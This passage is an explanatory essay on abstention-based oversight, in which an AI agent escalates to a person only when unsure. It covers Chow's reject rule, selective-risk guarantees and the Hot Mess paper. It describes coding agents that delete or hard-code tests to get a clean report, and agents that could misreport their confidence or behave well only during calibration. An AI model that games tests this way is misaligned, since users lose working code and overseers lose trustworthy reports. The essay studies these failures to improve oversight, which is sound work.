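# Why a confident AI policy is not necessarily a safe one when oversight relies on abstention

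## What is abstention-based oversight, and whose uncertainty does it use?

Abstention-based oversight means that a person reviews an AI system's decisions mainly when the system's own confidence is low or it asks for help. The system acts when it is confident and otherwise stops to let a person decide. This matters most for AI agents, which use tools to run code, send messages or change records, because a wrong action can do damage before anyone sees it.

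A commercial example is Devin, Cognition's coding agent. In May 2025, Cognition added a green, yellow or red score for how likely Devin is to complete a task. Devin goes ahead with its plan if the score is green and waits for the user's approval if it is yellow or red. Cognition advises teams with a backlog to leave green tickets to Devin, answer its questions on yellow ones, and give red ones to a human engineer.

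### From a proposed action to a reviewer

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but modern systems mostly learn theirs through training. Oversight by abstention adds a check that can block the chosen action before the system takes it.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets out the steps for a language model facing a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. The model first makes a prediction, then estimates the probability that the prediction is correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model escalates the case to a person, and otherwise it acts. The right threshold depends on how much of the reviewer's time an escalation takes and how much damage a wrong action does. If a wrong action is four times as bad as using the reviewer's time, the model should act only when it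 is at least 75% sure, because a one-in-four chance of that error is exactly as bad as a review.

A model can have a threshold for escalating cases even if nobody has written one down. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave several models an outside estimate of how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. That point was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A reviewer would therefore see few cases from GPT-5-mini and most cases from GPT-5-nano, although both models had the same kind of information and were made by the same company.

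*Confidence* can refer to several different numbers. The *action probability* is the probability that a policy gives to the action it picks, say 0.97 for "jump" in a video game. The *answer probability* is the probability that a language model gives to its answer. *Stated confidence* is the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is. *Agreement between repeated samples* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Stated confidence is often the only practical choice. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that most commercial interfaces hide the probabilities and that repeated sampling at every step of a long task is slow and expensive.

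*Abstention*, or the reject option, is what happens below the threshold. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as refusing to answer a query and includes partial refusals, such as an answer with a warning attached. For agents, the term has to cover declining to answer or act and leaving the case to a person, another system or a safe default.

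*Selective prediction* is the study of predictors that may abstain. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the system acts or answers, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those cases. Suppose a system meets 1,000 cases, acts on 800 and gets 40 of them wrong. If every error counts as one, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The 200 cases it passed on do not count toward selective risk. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 90% probability are right.

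### Why let the system choose what people see?

The alternative is for people to check everything, but people are bad at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

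Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code, where they might have taken more care. Still, the decline over a session is the part that speaks for abstention. If attention wears out with every routine request, a reviewer who sees five selected cases may do better than one who sees five hundred. (The automated check itself is a separate classifier that examines each command. It does not depend on how sure the agent is, so it is not abstention-based oversight in the sense used here.)

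Long tasks are also harder for people to oversee. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The research also found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

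In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues for building supervision around these requests. The argument starts from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training or calibration and those in use. A system presumably behaved acceptably in training, or nobody would have deployed it, so when it misbehaves later, the likely cause is something that changed. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults that were present all along but too rare for anyone to notice.

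Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that was always clear, but in use finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and the training data fit all three. Even a cleverer robot could not be trusted to generalise correctly from the same data, because they don't show what people want. The designers could add vases to the training, but they cannot anticipate every object the robot will meet. Plaut also rejects constant supervision, because there are too few people, they respond too slowly, and a supervising AI could also misjudge the vase.

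In *agent-requested supervision*, the agent learns to recognise when it is uncertain or in unfamiliar territory and asks a *mentor*, a person or stronger system, for help. While it waits for an answer, it does nothing or falls back on a policy known to be safe. This could let one person supervise many agents.

Some evidence suggests that current systems can do a version of this. Plaut reports an experiment in which colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools and added an instruction to quit in certain situations, such as when the model could not rule out negative consequences. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. That is a good tradeoff, but Plaut acknowledges that the experiment could not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of simply reminding a model about safety.

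Agents probably won't ask without such a reminder. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that training and benchmarks reward agents for continuing when they lack the information or authority to do so. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets full marks, while one that stops to check may run out of steps. They cite a finding that graders of web agents give zero points both for abstaining and for leaking someone's credit card details. They propose tying each pause to a missing input, an unverified fact or a missing permission, rather than to the model's general confidence.

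A more basic objection is that the scheme assumes a cooperative agent. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but replies that agent-requested supervision belongs in training, where designers try to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. Plaut does not offer it as a way to catch misaligned systems after deployment. This is a large concession, and it is easy to overlook when a finished product uses a confidence threshold as a safety feature.

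### Three doubts under one word

The coffee robot may be certain that it can sweep its arm across the counter, but it is uncertain whether it should. The word "uncertainty" covers both cases, and in oversight it also covers a third. A programming example shows all three.

A developer tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works correctly. The agent is allowed to edit any file in the project, including the tests, and it is sure, correctly, that deleting the failing tests would make the failures go away. Such cases have been reported. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file", and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting tests among the known ways coding agents earn a reward without doing the work.

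*Competence uncertainty* is doubt about whether the system can achieve a given aim. Both the agent and the overseer can have this doubt about the agent. A trial run or a record of similar tasks reduces it. There is almost none here if the aim is a report without failures, because deletion will achieve that and the agent can rerun the tests to make sure. A stated confidence of 99% would be well calibrated, because calibration takes the standard of success as given. Selective risk does too, so if the designers count a case as an error only when a test fails, the deletion is recorded as a success.

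*Value uncertainty* is the system's doubt about what the people it serves want. Evidence about those people reduces it, such as an answer to a question, the project's written rules, or a correction the developer made last week. In the example, the developer almost certainly wants working code, and the agent could confirm this with a single question. But the agent has to be in doubt before it can ask, and an agent that takes the instruction literally may have no doubt.

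Several researchers have tried to score this doubt separately. Matsnev observes that a single low confidence score can mean either that the task is hard or that the request is vague ("find me a shirt", with no size or colour), and that a vague request calls for a question to the user. Matsnev's agent therefore reports both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, and it asks for clarification when that uncertainty is high enough. On a set of simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this raised F1, a combined measure of asking when needed and only when needed, by 73% over an agent with a single confidence score. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a similar split, in which the agent asks the user when it is unsure of the goal and checks the facts to resolve the remaining doubt. Wen and colleagues use three scores,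 for whether a query is answerable, how confident the model is and how well the exchange fits human values, and any one of them can trigger abstention.

These improve on a single number and would probably help the coffee robot. It is less clear that they would protect the tests, since "make the failing tests pass" has no missing detail like the shirt size. An agent could rate the request as fully specified and delete the file.

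*Intent uncertainty* is the overseer's doubt about what the system is aiming at. Because the overseer is outside the system, the system's confidence in its own success doesn't settle that doubt. For example, two agents might each honestly report 99% confidence that the tests will pass, when one is aiming at working code and has found the bug, and the other is aiming at a report without failures and is about to delete a file. Their reports don't help the overseer tell them apart. Reading the proposed changes would help, as would watching the agents in a situation where the two aims lead to different actions, but neither would give certainty. Plaut notes that an agent's true goal is not directly observable and may not even be a coherent concept, but still sees a significant difference between trying to be safe and failing, and not trying.

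*ImpossibleBench* creates situations of this kind. Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the written task description, then told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An agent that complies must fail, so every pass is proof that the agent took a shortcut. When the tests contained a single wrong expected value, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles.

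On the software tasks whose tests contradicted each other, they also let models stop and flag an error in the task for a person. GPT-5's rate of shortcuts fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So an option to abstain can prevent the behaviour in the example, at least in some models. But the instruction was to flag errors in the task, not actions the models felt unsure about, and a model that can pass the tests with a shortcut has no particular reason to feel unsure.

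An agent that aims for the clean report has a *misaligned policy*, one that pursues something other than what its designers or users intend. A policy can be misaligned without hiding it, as the agent in the example is. The agent might have acquired its aim because training rewarded tricks with the tests. The aim might also come from *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If the agent could never edit the tests during training, fixing the code and getting the tests to pass would have looked like the same goal, and the difference would first appear when a user gave the agent permission to edit them.

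If this agent defers to the overseer only when its confidence is below 75%, it will act without review, because it is 99% confident that it can do what it is about to do. A second threshold for uncertainty about values might stop it, but only if the agent has such uncertainty to report. The overseer may doubt the agent's aim, but that doubt doesn't trigger a review, because the scheme calls the overseer only when the agent is unsure.

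## What does a reject option guarantee, and under what assumptions?

The 75% threshold in that example follows from a rule that C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out in 1957 and developed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The 1957 paper was about machines that read characters. When a character is smudged, the machine can guess or pass it to a clerk, and the rule gives the point at which passing it on has a lower expected loss than guessing.

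Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d. The machine has a probability for every class the input might belong to. If it answers with a class that has probability p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that answer is 1 − p. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class. Call its probability p_max. Answering costs 1 − p_max on average and rejecting costs d, so the machine should answer only if

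1 − p_max ≤ d, which is the same as p_max ≥ 1 − d.

If a review is a quarter as bad as an error, then d = 0.25 and the threshold is 0.75. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if a review is more than half as bad as an error, the machine should never reject anything.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule at d = 0.2 only requires knowing whether the top class has a probability above 0.8. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96.

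But the probabilities have to be right. Chow showed that, if they are, the error rate follows from the rejection rate alone. When d falls slightly below some value t, the newly rejected cases are those with an error probability of t. Adding up these slices gives the error rate without checking any answers. This would be very useful to an overseer, but it no longer holds when the probabilities are wrong, and neither does the proof that the rule is the best one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

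### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Chow's rule also needs a price for rejection, which designers often don't have. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver: it is hard to say what that costs compared with a driving error. They work with coverage and selective risk instead. Let g(x) be 1 if the system accepts case x and 0 if it rejects it, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

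coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Multiplying by g(x) removes the losses on rejected cases, and dividing by the coverage turns the rest into an average over accepted cases.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a system accepts 900 and gets 98% of them right, which leaves 18 errors. It rejects the other 100, on which it would have made 50 errors. Without a reject option, the error rate is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. With it, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 18 in 900, or 2%.

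The system hasn't become any better at the task. It makes the same 18 errors as before, and the reviewer sees none of them. The reviewer's accuracy doesn't affect selective risk, which is 2%, but it determines what happens to the other 50 errors. A reviewer who gets 90 of the 100 cases right brings the total to 28 errors, or 2.8% of all cases. One who approves whatever the system would have answered brings the overall error rate back to 6.8%.

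A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold rises. The example gives two points on this curve, 6.8% risk at full coverage and 2% at 90% coverage. A perfect confidence score would rank all 68 errors last, so risk would be zero at any coverage up to 93.2%. With a random score, the curve would be flat at 6.8%.

Real scores lie in between, and the choice of score matters a great deal. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, selecting by answer probability gave an error rate of 10%, while selecting by how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network gave more than 20%.

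Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good curve. A system that reports 93.2% confidence in each of the 1,000 cases is perfectly calibrated, but because the scores are identical, they can't help decide which cases to reject. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser notes that rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot fix a poor ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between a real curve and a perfect one to five sources: cases that are inherently unpredictable, limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

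Designers who can't assign a penalty to rejection can instead aim for the most coverage at a given selective risk, or the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as a penalty does. The system should accept cases whose expected loss is below some threshold, reject those above it, and choose randomly for cases exactly at the threshold. This holds for any fixed classifier, not only the best possible one, and the score used for rejection only has to rank cases correctly by expected loss.

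A target for selective risk applies to the average chance of error across accepted cases, so the threshold for a single case is normally higher than the target. Suppose the target is 2% and the system has accepted 900 cases that average a 1% chance of error. It can then accept 112 more cases that each have a 10% chance of error and still meet the target. The optimal rule will accept them because it answers as many cases as the target allows.

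Researchers often compare methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random, but review processes don't set coverage that way. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) studied numerical predictions where abstaining carries a fixed penalty. They prove that neither a similar area measure nor the usual measure of calibration error consistently ranks models by how useful they are for deciding whether to predict or abstain. So a better score on an uncertainty benchmark is weak evidence that an escalation rule will work better.

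### From a labelled sample to a promise about new cases

The 2% in the example describes 900 particular cases, and a designer needs to know about the ones still to come. The usual approach is to set aside a *calibration set*, which is a collection of cases with known right answers that played no part in training. (The name is confusing. The set serves to choose the threshold, and the confidence score can stay as badly calibrated as it was.)

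Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts the calibration cases by confidence, tries a threshold and counts the errors among the cases above it. It then computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. The bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors would be only δ, a small probability that the designer chooses. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each try halves the range left to search, so 1,000 cases take ten tries.

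With 18 errors in 900 accepted cases and δ = 5%, the bound is about 3%. A designer who observes this 2% error rate can therefore promise a rate of at most about 3% on accepted cases, provided the threshold was fixed beforehand. If the designer tries several thresholds, one can sometimes look good by luck, so the method divides δ by the number tried. With ten thresholds, the bound rises to about 3.5%.

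On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while answering more than 78% of the cases. On ImageNet, they could guarantee at most 2% while answering almost 60%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the same 2% guarantee allowed the network to answer only 21% of the cases. Each guarantee held with a probability of 99.9%, which is the chance that the calibration set wasn't misleading rather than the chance that any particular answer is right.

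Because the method doesn't depend on the predictor's internals, it also works for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies a version of it to seven models, using agreement between ten sampled answers as the confidence score. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time. With a target error rate of 5% among accepted answers, it answered 66% of the questions, and an average of 4.4% of those answers were wrong. Vicuna-7B was wrong 41% of the time, and in 100 random splits of the data the method never found a threshold that met the 5% target. In that case the method reports that the target is unattainable, which is better for an overseer than a threshold without a guarantee.

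The choice of bound matters in practice. For 18 errors in 900 cases, Hoeffding's simpler formula gives an upper bound of 6%, twice the exact bound. On TriviaQA, a free-form question-answering test, Hoeffding's bound did not certify the 5% target in any split for six of the seven models, while the exact bound certified it in at least one split for every model.

Under the theorem, a run that returns no threshold counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate in the runs that do return one. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a target error rate of 5%, 86 of the 100 splits returned no threshold, and accepted answers in the other 14 had an average error rate of 5.5%. The average can exceed the target because a threshold that barely passes has often passed by luck.

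The theorem also requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the length of the list. Dong and Shinnou's procedure instead scans every score in the calibration set and uses the full δ each time. They justify this with a statistical method that tests thresholds in order, but that method stops at the first failure, while their procedure continues testing. The measured error rates were mostly below target, so this is probably a small problem for question answering, but it would matter more to someone who relied on the theorem.

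A closely related approach, *conformal abstention*, takes its name from conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to build, for each new case, a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Rabanser explains that a system can abstain when this set is too large to be useful. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for rules that abstain below a threshold and control the selective risk.

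### What the designer has to assume

The first assumption is that calibration cases resemble later ones. Dong and Shinnou assume *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and a future case would not change their joint probability. If every calibration case for the coffee robot has a clear counter, the bound doesn't apply to a kitchen with a vase in it.

Lee and colleagues try to do without this assumption. Their system picks a threshold for each question and adjusts it after the user gives a thumbs up or down. One judgement can inform many thresholds, because when the user marks an answer wrong, every threshold low enough to let that answer through would have led to the same error. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of errors above the target grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so the excess shrinks toward zero as a share of all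 questions. This holds even if the questions shift or an adversary chooses them, provided the adversary reacts only to the system's past behavior and not to its current decision. The method still learns from errors after they reach the user, which is more acceptable for trivia questions than for an agent that deletes files.

The labels must also express what people want. The alignment guarantees in Dong and Shinnou's title concern whether an answer matches a reference answer. For TriviaQA, they count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.6 on an automatic measure of sentence similarity, which is reasonable for trivia. But the theorem holds for any yes-or-no label, including one that doesn't express what people want.

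The score must rank errors below correct answers, although this affects how useful the guarantee is and not whether it is true. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that their theorem holds for any score, but that with a badly skewed one the certified bound may end up far from the target. In other words, a bad score costs coverage or leaves the designer with no acceptable threshold. (Rules that answer only when all plausible hypotheses agree do not use a single model's score in this way.)

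Finally, the policy must not change in response to the test. Dong and Shinnou require the model, including the randomness in its answers, to stay fixed between calibration and use. A developer can violate this assumption by updating the model. Rabanser shows that an operator can also manipulate confidence scores deliberately, by training a model to have artificially low confidence for chosen groups of people while its overall accuracy stays high. The operator can then deny those people service under the pretence of doubt.

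### When more abstention makes accuracy worse

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only an average, which can hide a group of cases where high confidence goes with more errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for such groups in five datasets where classifiers were known to pick up misleading cues. In one dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

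Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by correct label and misleading cue, then raised the confidence threshold and tracked the accuracy of the accepted answers. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were mixed:

- On CelebA, where the task is to tell hair colour from photographs and gender is the misleading cue, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system abstained more.
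- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system abstained on half of all cases. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain the falls using the *margin*, which is the confidence score with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero and leaves the confident answers, so its effect on accuracy depends on how many of those are right and how many are wrong. They prove that, for symmetric distributions that meet a condition on their shape (bell curves do), raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it was at least 50% without abstention, and never improves it if it was below 50%.

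Suppose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −0.5 for a group that makes up 5% of cases and on 1.5 for all other cases. Without abstention, accuracy is 31% in the group and 90% overall. If the system abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, overall accuracy rises to 97%, but accuracy in the group falls to 18%. The group's share of errors on accepted cases rises from 35% to 72%. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy would conclude that the reject option works very well.

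Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained models to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst, which made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets. But this training requires someone to label the groups, which is possible only for groups they have already thought of.

### Where a wrong goal breaks the guarantee

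These theorems don't depend on why a system makes an error, so in principle they cover errors that come from a wrong goal. Suppose the designers of the coding agent check 1,000 calibration tasks by hand and label every deleted test as an error, even if the final report is clean. The agent deletes tests in 3% of the tasks, always with a stated confidence of 99%. These cases are among the last that a higher threshold would reject, so no useful threshold brings the selective risk below 1%, and the method returns no threshold for a 1% target. The designers learn that the agent should not act alone, without needing a theory of its goals. If later tasks resemble these, the guarantee covers deleted tests as well as it covers ordinary bugs.

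However, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. With a target of 5%, the method could let the agent act even if it made thirty deletions per thousand tasks. The designers could repeat the calculation, counting only deletions as errors, and set a much stricter target for those, but they would have to check many tasks. If n accepted tasks contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at δ = 5% is about 3/n. To promise fewer than one deletion in 10,000 tasks, the designers would need about 30,000 checked tasks with no deletions.

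The assumption that the labels are correct will probably fail first, because checking 30,000 tasks by hand takes far more work than using the test report. If the designers count passing tests as success, the measured selective risk falls as the agent deletes more tests. The theorem still holds, but only for the risk measured by those tests.

Correct labels don't help if the agent couldn't edit the tests during calibration, because the bound will be low but will stop applying as soon as a user allows such edits. This is goal misgeneralization seen from the designer's side. As with the X-rays, two things that occurred together in the data no longer did so for the people who needed the system most. Lee and colleagues' feedback method could adapt to the change, but only if users notice the deleted tests. A user who sees a clean report may well give it a thumbs up.

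An agent that could recognise a calibration run and behave well during it would be even harder to deal with. It would behave well on every extra calibration task, so adding tasks would keep lowering the bound without changing the risk in use, whereas more data normally brings the bound closer to the true risk.

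## Why can a policy be sure of its action and still have the wrong goal?

An agent trained to play a video game by reinforcement learning starts out acting almost at random. Whenever an action leads to more reward than expected, training makes the policy more likely to choose it in similar situations. Eventually, the policy may give "jump" a probability of 0.97 at the edge of every gap. That number reflects how strongly training favoured jumping there, not whether the jump will succeed, let alone whether people will accept the result.

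The reward can fit more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and agents learned to head for the end instead of the coin. An agent facing a gap can give "jump" a high probability under either goal, because both require crossing the gap.

Suppose the designers replace the action probability with something better: a calibrated probability that the action will achieve the policy's goal. For some action it is 0.99. The overseer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the policy has the intended goal, and anything it does for another goal is unacceptable. Then

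P(acceptable) = P(right goal) × P(action achieves it) = 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693

If the agent may act without review at 0.95 or above, its 0.99 chance of achieving its goal is enough to let the action through, although the action has nearly a one-in-three chance of being unacceptable. Making the agent more skilled hardly helps. If its chance of achieving its goal rises to 0.999, the chance that its action is acceptable is still only 0.699, and a perfectly skilled agent reaches 0.7. An agent with a 0.90 chance of achieving its goal would have to ask for review, although its actions are only slightly less likely to be acceptable (0.63). So as skill improves, the reviewer sees fewer cases, but the risk from a wrong goal stays the same.

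A wrong goal can still lead to acceptable actions. If it never did, someone would probably have noticed in training. Let q be the chance that an action is acceptable even though the goal is wrong. The total chance of an acceptable action is then 0.693 + 0.3q, which reaches 0.95 once q is about 0.86. The threshold is therefore reasonable as long as the wrong goal and the right one nearly always lead to the same behaviour. For the coding agent, q is close to 1 while it cannot edit the tests and drops when a user lets it edit them, but the policy's 0.99 confidence in its action may not change.

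The 0.7 is an invented figure for the probability that the policy has the right goal, rather than the share of cases in which it does. The policy has one goal throughout, so under the original assumption either about 990 of its next 1,000 actions are acceptable or none are. Checking more cases averages out ordinary errors, but not this uncertainty. If the policy behaves acceptably in even a single case where the wrong goal would certainly have made it misbehave, the 0.7 rises to 1. If both goals lead to the same action, the 0.7 doesn't change, however many successes the overseer watches.

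As with the guarantees on selective risk, labels of what people accept would help. In this example, a score fitted to those labels would be about 0.69, so the agent would defer. But if the designer had labelled cases where the two goals lead to different actions, they could also have used those labels to correct the goal.

### Do models fail consistently?

The example assumes a policy that reliably pursues the wrong goal. Many language model failures look more haphazard. If most of them are, abstention is more promising, because inconsistent answers to the same question reveal that a model is unreliable even when it states high confidence in each one.

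Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error is haphazard. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average response and the target. *Variance* is how widely the individual responses scatter around that average. (In classical statistics, the scatter comes from training the model again on different data. Here the model stays fixed, and the scatter comes from the random sampling of its answers and from changes to the prompt.) They then define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

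error-incoherence = total variance / total error

At 0, the model makes the same errors every time. At 1, its average response is right and all the error comes from scatter.

The arithmetic is easiest for software tests, where a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the target is always 1. If an agent passes a test in a fraction m of its runs, the error is 1 − m, the squared bias is (1 − m)² and the variance is m(1 − m). Two agents can each fail half the time in different ways. The first always passes half of the tests and always fails the others, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in half of its runs, so its error of 0.5 is 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance, and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Running the agents again would expose the second one, but the first would look dependable even on the tests it always fails.

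For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to assign a probability to each option. They then split the error into bias and variance using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the average response, and variance is the average divergence between that average response and each individual response. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar patterns.

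The experiments, run in summer 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each question got at least 30 responses. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten different sets of example questions, with three responses per set.

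In every model and kind of task reported, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning could be a sign of harder questions, but splitting the responses to each question at the median length controls for difficulty. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was quite noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps toward a function's minimum. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

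Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but bias did not change. Repeated sampling therefore helps only with errors caused by variance.

Hägele and colleagues' main result should make people somewhat less worried about confident agents with wrong goals. On long tasks, where human review is hardest, the failures were increasingly of the kind that repeated samples expose. Asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time. An overseer who saw this would be unlikely to conclude that the model had a settled aim of staying switched on, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal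 nobody trained for.

### How far does that reassurance go?

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it almost never fails and could pursue a goal very effectively. RobertM adds that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim. The small networks that failed to reach the minimum had high bias, but nobody would call them misaligned. One of the paper's researchers replied, accepting part of the criticism and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

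RobertM is also right that the evidence on size is mixed. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues' summary now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and the effect of long reasoning as their most robust finding.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that finding. It suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more. If so, longer responses would scatter more because of how people write exam questions, whatever model answers them. Splitting the responses to each question by length doesn't rule this out. The explanation is harder to apply to the software tasks, which have no options to choose from. The safety results need caution for a separate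 reason, because Hägele and colleagues left sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend out of the multiple-choice version.

The researchers acknowledge the most important limit for oversight. They split bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, since everyone wants the right answer to a science question. Where the objective is poorly specified, they worry that the second gap would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the rest of the error. An agent rewarded in training for a clean test report has this second kind of bias, and it would delete tests more consistently as it improved.

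The experiments also couldn't have revealed a hidden goal that has no effect on exam answers. Such a goal would in principle count as bias, but only on a task where it changed the model's behavior. RobertM objects that the paper assumes models don't deceive on purpose. A model that did could also misreport its confidence.

Even without deception, agreement between repeated samples doesn't show whether a policy's goal is right. In the earlier example, each run achieves the policy's goal with probability 0.99. If thirty runs are independent, all of them will achieve it about 74% of the time. That figure is the same whether the goal is right or wrong, because all the runs come from one policy with one goal. Agreement between them can help estimate the 0.99, but it contains no information about the 0.7.

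Inconsistent behaviour can also hide a consistent goal. A coding agent might delete a test file in one run, weaken a test in another and hard-code the expected result in a third. An automatic comparison of the code would find a lot of disagreement, although the agent was trying to get a clean test report every time. Under oversight that relies on abstention, this disagreement would fortunately bring in a reviewer, but it would not be evidence that the agent had no goal.

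### Errors that look like certainty

In practice, disagreement between runs does reveal a useful share of errors. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking up and combining several documents. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74% to 87% for the agent built on Llama 3.1 70B, at 54% coverage. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 88% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 62% coverage, and by only about one percentage point with Gemini 3 Pro.

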